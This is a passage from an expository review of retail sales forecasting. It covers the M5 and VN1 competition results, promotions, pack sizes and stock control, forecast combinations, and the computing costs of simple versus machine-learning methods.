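Even the weights in an average of forecasts are hard to estimate accurately. Iyer and Dabbeeru cite earlier work by Smith and Wallis, who attribute how well equal weights perform to the error in estimating better ones. The M5 winner also used an equally weighted average of six LightGBM models for each series.

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) reports a similar result for monthly M5 sales, with only 63 observations per series. The best method per product and store was a damped form of simple smoothing, narrowly ahead of the pretrained models TimesFM and FlowState. M5 may have been in the pretrained models' training data, which would have helped them, so the result is unlikely to understate their ability.

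### Whether Walmart is too easy

Kolassa suspects that exponential smoothing did well in the M5 because Walmart promotes little, which leaves few predictable jumps in sales for a more elaborate model to exploit. Most retailers promote heavily, so on this view the M5 understates how much a better model could help them. Kolassa argues from experience in retail forecasting and doesn't measure the effect.

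Theodorou and colleagues found that M5 is representative, even though they compared it with the Greek chain and Corporación Favorita, which both rely on promotions and discounts. Their finding need not conflict with the argument above, because they compared only the sales series and deliberately ignored prices, promotions and other explanatory variables.

They computed 836 statistics for each series at daily, weekly and monthly frequency and kept 42 after removing the redundant or uninformative ones. They then placed all the series on a two-dimensional map, with similar series close together, and divided it into 900 squares. Squares that contained Favorita series but no M5 series made up 5.6% of the map and held 2.5% of Favorita's series. For the Greek chain, the figures were 0.7% and 0.4%.

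This test is lenient because a single M5 series is enough for a square to count as covered. The choice of statistics may also matter. Theodorou and colleagues kept only those that differed between Walmart's states, stores, categories or departments, and could have excluded one that mainly reflects promotions.

The larger problem is that a sales series does not show which jumps the retailer could have foreseen. Suppose a product usually sells one or two packs a day and sells twelve on one Saturday. At Walmart, the cause might be one customer buying for a large family party, while at a chain that runs promotions it might be an offer planned six weeks earlier. The sales figures and the 42 statistics would be the same in both cases, but only the second chain could have forecast the jump. M5 can therefore be representative in Theodorou and colleagues' sense and still be a poor guide to how much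 a model that uses a promotion plan can gain.

The M5 benchmarks don't show whether data on price promotions improves forecasts for individual products. Makridakis and colleagues added SNAP days and special events to a version of exponential smoothing that forecast total sales and split that forecast among products. The error fell by 25.5% for the total but rose by 0.2% at product-store level. Neither variable is a price promotion, and both could change a product's forecast only by changing the total.

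Data from other retailers partly support Kolassa. For the Rossmann drugstores, information about promotions and closures improved forecasts far more than the choice of model did, though closures probably account for much of that. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared two elaborate models on nine datasets. For products with frequent price cuts, LightGBM was clearly more accurate on six of the datasets, but for products that never had a price cut, the models were about equally accurate. The choice of model therefore seems to matter more where promotions are common. Neither model is a simple baseline, so the comparison does not measure the gain that Kolassa expects.

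### What the 7.5% figure means

Only 7.5% of the Accuracy-track teams beat exponential smoothing, but this is weak evidence for simple methods because many of the other teams hardly competed. Most teams made a single submission, and 2,939 submitted forecasts only in the first phase, before the organisers released the last four weeks of training data. Leaving out those 2,939 teams raises the share to at most 16%. Some of the remaining teams also failed to choose their best entry. If every team had picked its most accurate submission, 12.2% would have beaten exponential smoothing, although no team could have known at the time which submission that was.

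The figure also depends on the benchmark, and elaborate methods would have looked much more successful against ARIMA. Summing ARIMA forecasts of the product-store series gave an overall score of 0.908, far worse than the 0.671 for exponential smoothing, even though the two were almost equal at product-store level. The ARIMA forecasts missed most of the weekly pattern in the totals, probably because the pattern was too faint in individual series for the software to include it. The seasonal naive forecast scored 0.847, and 35.8% of teams beat it, so at least that many beat ARIMA.

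Kolassa reports that the winner had a lower squared error than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. The winner could still be moderately better on nearly every product, because four weeks is too short a period for the better method to win reliably. Suppose a product's daily sales are Poisson with a mean of one unit, and one forecaster predicts 1 while another predicts 1.2. The first has the lower squared error only if the product sells at most 30 units in the 28 days, which happens 69% of the time. With the running example's larger variance, the share is about 64%.

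Exponential smoothing beat all five top entries on 19.3% of the series, but this is weak evidence that it was as good as they were. Six equally good methods with unrelated errors would each come first on 16.7% of the series. However, four of the five entries used LightGBM, and similar forecasts tend to do well on the same series and split the first places, which favours a method that differs.

The runner-up beat exponential smoothing on only 6.7% of the series, which Kolassa attributes partly to the runner-up's whole-number forecasts. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the mean, and for a slow seller a forecast of zero or one is usually further from the mean than a fractional forecast. The entry still finished second because the competition's score gave most of its weight to totals and to products with high dollar sales.

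### Luck and the choice of test period

A competition with thousands of entries and one test period will also reward some luck. Ma and Fildes built two versions of the pooled LightGBM model, one that used its own forecasts as inputs for later days and one that did not. For total sales, the first version had the lowest error of five models in the four weeks before the final test, at 0.213, and the highest in the final test, at 0.537. The second version had the highest error in the earlier period, at 0.565, and the lowest in the final test, at 0.188. They attribute this reversal to errors that sometimes move together across thousands of products, which training on single products does not prevent.

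The M5 ranking has been called "somewhat of a lottery". Luck probably did decide the order of the leading teams, but it is a weaker explanation for the small gains on single products. The fourth-placed team was surprised by its own result, because its method had done poorly in earlier periods. At product-store level, though, the first LightGBM version had the lowest error of the five models in all five periods, 9% to 11% below a regression fitted to each series separately. The comparison favours LightGBM because the regression did not use recent sales, but the advantage was not a chance result from one four-week period.

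The VN1 competition of 2024 shows that a single test period can affect how well a baseline scores. Its organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, describes it in the practitioners' journal *Foresight* (2025). More than 250 individuals and teams forecast 13 weeks of online sellers' sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. The score added the absolute error to the overall bias, both as percentages of sales, so it did not evaluate quantile forecasts.

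| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner | 46.4% |
| Naive forecast | 50.7% |
| Average of the last 12 weeks | 80.5% |

Only about ten entries beat the naive forecast, and the one competitor who submitted it came 12th. The test period ran from 8 January to 1 April, so the 12-week average included Christmas and was far too high. The last observed week happened to be a good predictor of the quiet months that followed. Vandeput thinks the naive forecast would probably have lost this advantage if the test had come a few weeks later, and concedes that a single test phase is "always prone to luck".

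The winning entry gave ARIMA 30% of the weight in an average that also included LightGBM. Vandeput still advises against ARIMA because it is slow and handles zeros badly. The winning entry took 262 minutes to produce its forecasts, while most of the other leading entries took ten minutes or less.

The VN1 results support the view that a simple method can be hard to beat, but the margin depends on the baseline. The winner's score was 8% lower than the naive forecast's and 42% lower than the moving average's. A retailer choosing between these two simple baselines in December would have had little reason to expect such a difference.

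## What better sales quantiles are worth in stock control

On product-store series, the best methods have a quantile loss roughly 8% to 17% below ARIMA's. A store gains from this only if the better quantiles change its orders, and most products come in packs larger than the differences between forecasts.

### Pack sizes

Kolassa usually finds that more accurate retail forecasts have surprisingly little effect on stock. Suppose a product sells three units in a week, and one method had forecast four and another six. The forecast of four is better, but if the shelf is empty and the supplier ships packs of eight, the store orders one pack with either forecast. If six units are in stock, it orders nothing in either case.

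Kolassa examined the pack sizes in which one European retailer's stores order 929 products. The stores could order only 168 of them (18%) as single units. The most common pack held twelve units (381 products), the next most common held six (159), and about half the products came in packs of twelve or more. Kolassa knew of no published data on pack sizes, so it is hard to tell how typical this retailer is.

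He compared these sizes with the 0.975 quantiles that his static count benchmarks gave on the M5 data. Depending on the method, 73% to 90% of the quantiles were at most six units, and one pack of twelve would cover 88% to 97% of them. Two methods with significantly different pinball losses may therefore lead to much the same stock.

The comparison combines one retailer's packs with another's sales, and it uses quantiles for a single day. A store with one delivery a week needs the quantile of a whole week's sales. For the running example, a product whose daily sales follow a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.25, the 0.975 quantile is 5 units for a day and, if the days are independent, 16 for a week. Packs hide less of the difference between forecasts when deliveries are infrequent. Kolassa says a full analysis would need both the delivery schedule and the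 pack sizes.

### One product ordered in twelves

Suppose a store sells the product in the running example. The correct 0.975 quantile is 5 units, and ARIMA's normal distribution gives 3.94, which the store rounds to 4. Every evening the store checks the shelf and, if the stock is below the quantile, orders enough packs to reach it. The delivery arrives before opening.

If two units are left and the pack size is twelve, both forecasts lead to an order of one pack. The orders differ only when exactly four units are left, which happens on about one evening in 25. The store with the correct quantile then orders a pack at once, while the store with ARIMA's quantile waits for the next sale, about two days later on average.

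Holding twelve extra units for two days, on one evening in 25, adds about one unit to the average stock. The higher quantile would add the same amount if the store could order single units. So ordering in packs makes most orders identical under the two quantiles, but the forecast still affects average stock. Packs do reduce its effect on shortages, as the table shows.

| Store orders when stock is below | Pack size | Average stock at opening | Days with too little stock |
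|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (ARIMA) | 1 | 4 | 3.7% |
| 5 (correct quantile) | 1 | 5 | 2.0% |
| 4 (ARIMA) | 12 | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| 5 (correct quantile) | 12 | 10.5 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 12 | 7.5 | 2.3% |

With packs of twelve, the shelf is well filled on most days whichever forecast the store uses, and the store runs short on far fewer than the 2.5% of days it planned for. The store in the last row allows for this by reordering only when fewer than two units are left. It still meets its target and holds three fewer units on average than the store that orders at the correct quantile.

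In this example, a better ordering rule changes stock more than a better forecast does. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found a similar result in simulations on the M5 data. More accurate forecasts generally lowered stock costs, but optimising the stock policy could lower them further.

### The organisers' claim and the case of promotions

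The M5 organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, were more optimistic. They wrote that minor improvements in accuracy can substantially reduce stock and improve service, citing three studies. Kolassa objects that none of the three applies to a shop that reorders every day. One concerns the monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company. Another concerns aircraft spare parts, which are expensive and do not come in multi-unit packs. The third uses parameter values that he calls very unrealistic for retail.

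The organisers concede that turning lower errors into savings is "far from trivial", because the savings depend on each company's holding costs, facilities and ordering policy, and on assumptions about lost sales. They did not have these details for Walmart, so they could not test their claim in the competition.

Kolassa makes an exception for promotions, which can involve far more units than a pack holds. If one method forecasts 200 units for a promotion and another 260, the orders differ by five packs of twelve. Mistakes also do more harm. Customers are especially annoyed when a promoted item has run out, and leftovers can take up shelf space for a long time, so a retailer may even want a lower quantile during promotions than at other times. Walmart runs few promotions, so the M5 data provide the least evidence about the situation where accuracy probably matters most.

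### Simulated stock costs

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales on the M5 data, using quantile forecasts from popular methods. Accuracy mattered more when holding costs were similar to or higher than the cost of lost sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not necessarily the best for the store, especially for intermittent products and for stores with short lead times and frequent reviews, which are normal conditions for a supermarket. A likely reason is that a store with expensive lost sales orders by a high quantile, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy at that quantile.

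*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a larger benefit. It uses M5 data for one food department in California and charges 1 for each unit left over and 5 for each unit short. A convolutional neural network had the lowest cost, 18.7% below the naive forecast's. But the naive forecast is a very weak baseline on such series. In the M5 Uncertainty track, ARIMA's loss at product-store level was 38% below the naive forecast's, so the 18.7% gives little idea of what a retailer would gain by replacing ARIMA or exponential smoothing. Differences among the better models were small. The network with the lowest squared error had a stock cost only 0.8% above the minimum.

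*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) found that, on simulated demand for spare parts, the two most accurate models, both machine learning methods, did not have the lowest stock costs. Croston's method and its relatives were less accurate but could be substantially cheaper. The result depends on how the researchers generated the demand and set the costs, so it shows that the most accurate method can differ from the cheapest, but not how often this happens in shops.

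### Combining nine forecasts

Wang, Kang and Petropoulos tested whether a mixture of methods would serve a store better than any single one. Their study, *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, is the one in which ARIMA had the best discrete ranked probability score (DRPS) of nine single methods. It combines the nine by averaging their probabilities:

$$F_{\text{comb}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\, F_i(y)$$

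Here $F_i(y)$ is the probability that method $i$ gives to sales of $y$ units or fewer, and the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The simplest version gives every method a weight of one ninth. The others use the weights that minimise a measure such as the DRPS or the stock cost over 28 days of each product's results, and apply them to the following 28 days.

The table gives the cost per unit sold when each unit left over costs 1 and each missed sale costs 4, 9 or 19.

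| Method | Missed sale costs 4 | Missed sale costs 9 | Missed sale costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.589 | 2.222 | 2.956 |
| Best single method | 1.551 | 2.174 | 2.891 |
| Equal weights | 1.522 | 2.168 | 2.863 |
| Weights that minimise the DRPS | 1.550 | 2.194 | 2.909 |
| Weights that minimise past cost | 1.517 | 2.146 | 2.826 |

The best single method was the Poisson model with a moving mean in the first column and exponential smoothing in the other two. Compared with the best single method, equal weights reduced cost by 0.3% to 1.9%, and weights fitted to past cost reduced it by 1.3% to 2.2%. The fitted weights reduced cost by 3.4% to 4.5% compared with ARIMA alone. A retailer would not know in advance which single method would be best, so the comparison with ARIMA is probably closer to the choice it faces.

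The study found a trade-off between forecast scores and stock results. The weights that minimised the DRPS were the only ones to beat ARIMA on that score, but they led to costs 1% to 2% higher than equal weights did. Weights chosen for the logarithmic score gave the least stock of any combination but more lost sales than most. Even weights chosen with a score that focused on the top tenth of each distribution resulted in higher costs than ARIMA in all three columns. Equal weights needed no fitting and did well on most measures other than the DRPS.

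The simulation leaves out pack sizes, delivery schedules and stock carried over, and its cost equals the pinball loss at one quantile times a constant. The trade-off is therefore between scoring a whole distribution and scoring only the quantile the store uses. The study does not show how much of the 3.4% to 4.5% would remain in a shop that orders by the dozen.

*FAME* (2026) uses a more realistic test. It replays past demand through a fixed ordering rule with a 95% service target, carries stock forward between periods, and changes only the forecast. Its system chooses up to two forecasting models for each series instead of running them all. A loss that takes stock into account was 13.8% lower than with the best single model. Another version reduced the daily computing cost by a further 25% and kept most of the gain.

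### The price of computing

Combining nine methods requires running all nine. In *Wielding Occam's razor*, Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) instead removed models from the automatic procedures behind exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

The set of exponential smoothing models was cut from the 19 that the R software can safely fit to eight. The cut removed models with a multiplicative trend, which grows by a percentage each period and can explode, models with a trend that never flattens out, and models that combine multiplicative errors with additive seasonality. On 50,045 monthly series from earlier forecasting competitions, the eight models took 71% less time than the 19 and had a 10% lower average error. Compared with the software's default set, which already leaves out multiplicative trends, they took 54% less time and were about 0.5% more accurate.

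The ARIMA search covered every model whose total order, $p+q+P+Q$, was within a set limit. The interval score in the table is proportional to the sum of the pinball losses at the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles.

| Highest total order | Average error | Interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 8.969 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 8.727 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.931 | 8.762 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.941 | 9.111 | 255 |

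Point forecasts were best with a limit of four, but intervals were best with a limit of two, which took a thirtieth of the time. At the higher limits, a stepwise search such as `auto.arima` would take far less time than this full search. The series were monthly and most were not retail sales, so the best limit for a slow-selling product may differ.

Petropoulos and colleagues then forecast 13 successive four-week periods for 28,298 M5 product-store series. Only the six additive smoothing models suit series with zeros, and four of them remained in the reduced set of models.

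| Method | Scaled error | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM ensemble | 0.717 | 0.710 |
| Exponential smoothing, six models | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| Exponential smoothing, four models | 0.714 | 0.416 |

The ensemble imitates the winner of the M5 Accuracy track, which had beaten exponential smoothing by about 3% at this level. It leaves out half of the winner's models to save time. The test weights all products equally instead of by dollar sales, but it covers a full year instead of four weeks. The result supports simple methods for point forecasts, but the test did not include quantiles, which a store's safety stock depends on.

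Petropoulos and Spiliotis, writing in *Foresight* in 2025, add two more ways to save time. For simple exponential smoothing, trying only six values of the smoothing parameter (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) forecast as well as a finer search and took about 90% less time. Software also does not need to choose a new model each time new data arrive. On nearly 50,000 series, choosing one every four to eight months was best for most series. Petropoulos and Spiliotis expect the savings to multiply if a retailer uses all three shortcuts, but nobody had yet tested the combination.

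Petropoulos and colleagues assume a billion product-store series and a computing price of five cents per processor-hour. One round of forecasts then costs $9,850 with the LightGBM ensemble and $5,800 with the four smoothing models. With daily forecasts, the difference is about $1.5 million a year, or only 0.15 cents per series.

Stock savings could easily exceed the cloud bill. Suppose a product sells 73 units a year, each leftover unit costs one cent a day and each missed sale costs nine cents. Switching from ARIMA to the combination fitted to past cost would save 0.076 cents per unit sold, or about 5.5 cents a year. That is 15 times the cost of running the LightGBM ensemble on the series every day for a year. Even if pack sizes eliminated most of the saving, the cloud bill alone would be a weak reason to prefer a simple method.

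Deadlines are a stronger reason to avoid the ensemble. Each round needs 197,000 processor-hours, so finishing within the two hours that Lokad's customers typically allow would take nearly 100,000 processors. Staff time is also scarce, and Kolassa asks whether retailers should spend it on improving accuracy or on challenging the constraints in their supply chains. In the ordering example, supplying the product in single units instead of packs of twelve would cut its average stock from 10.5 units to 5 and still meet the service target, although staff would have to handle many more small deliveries.
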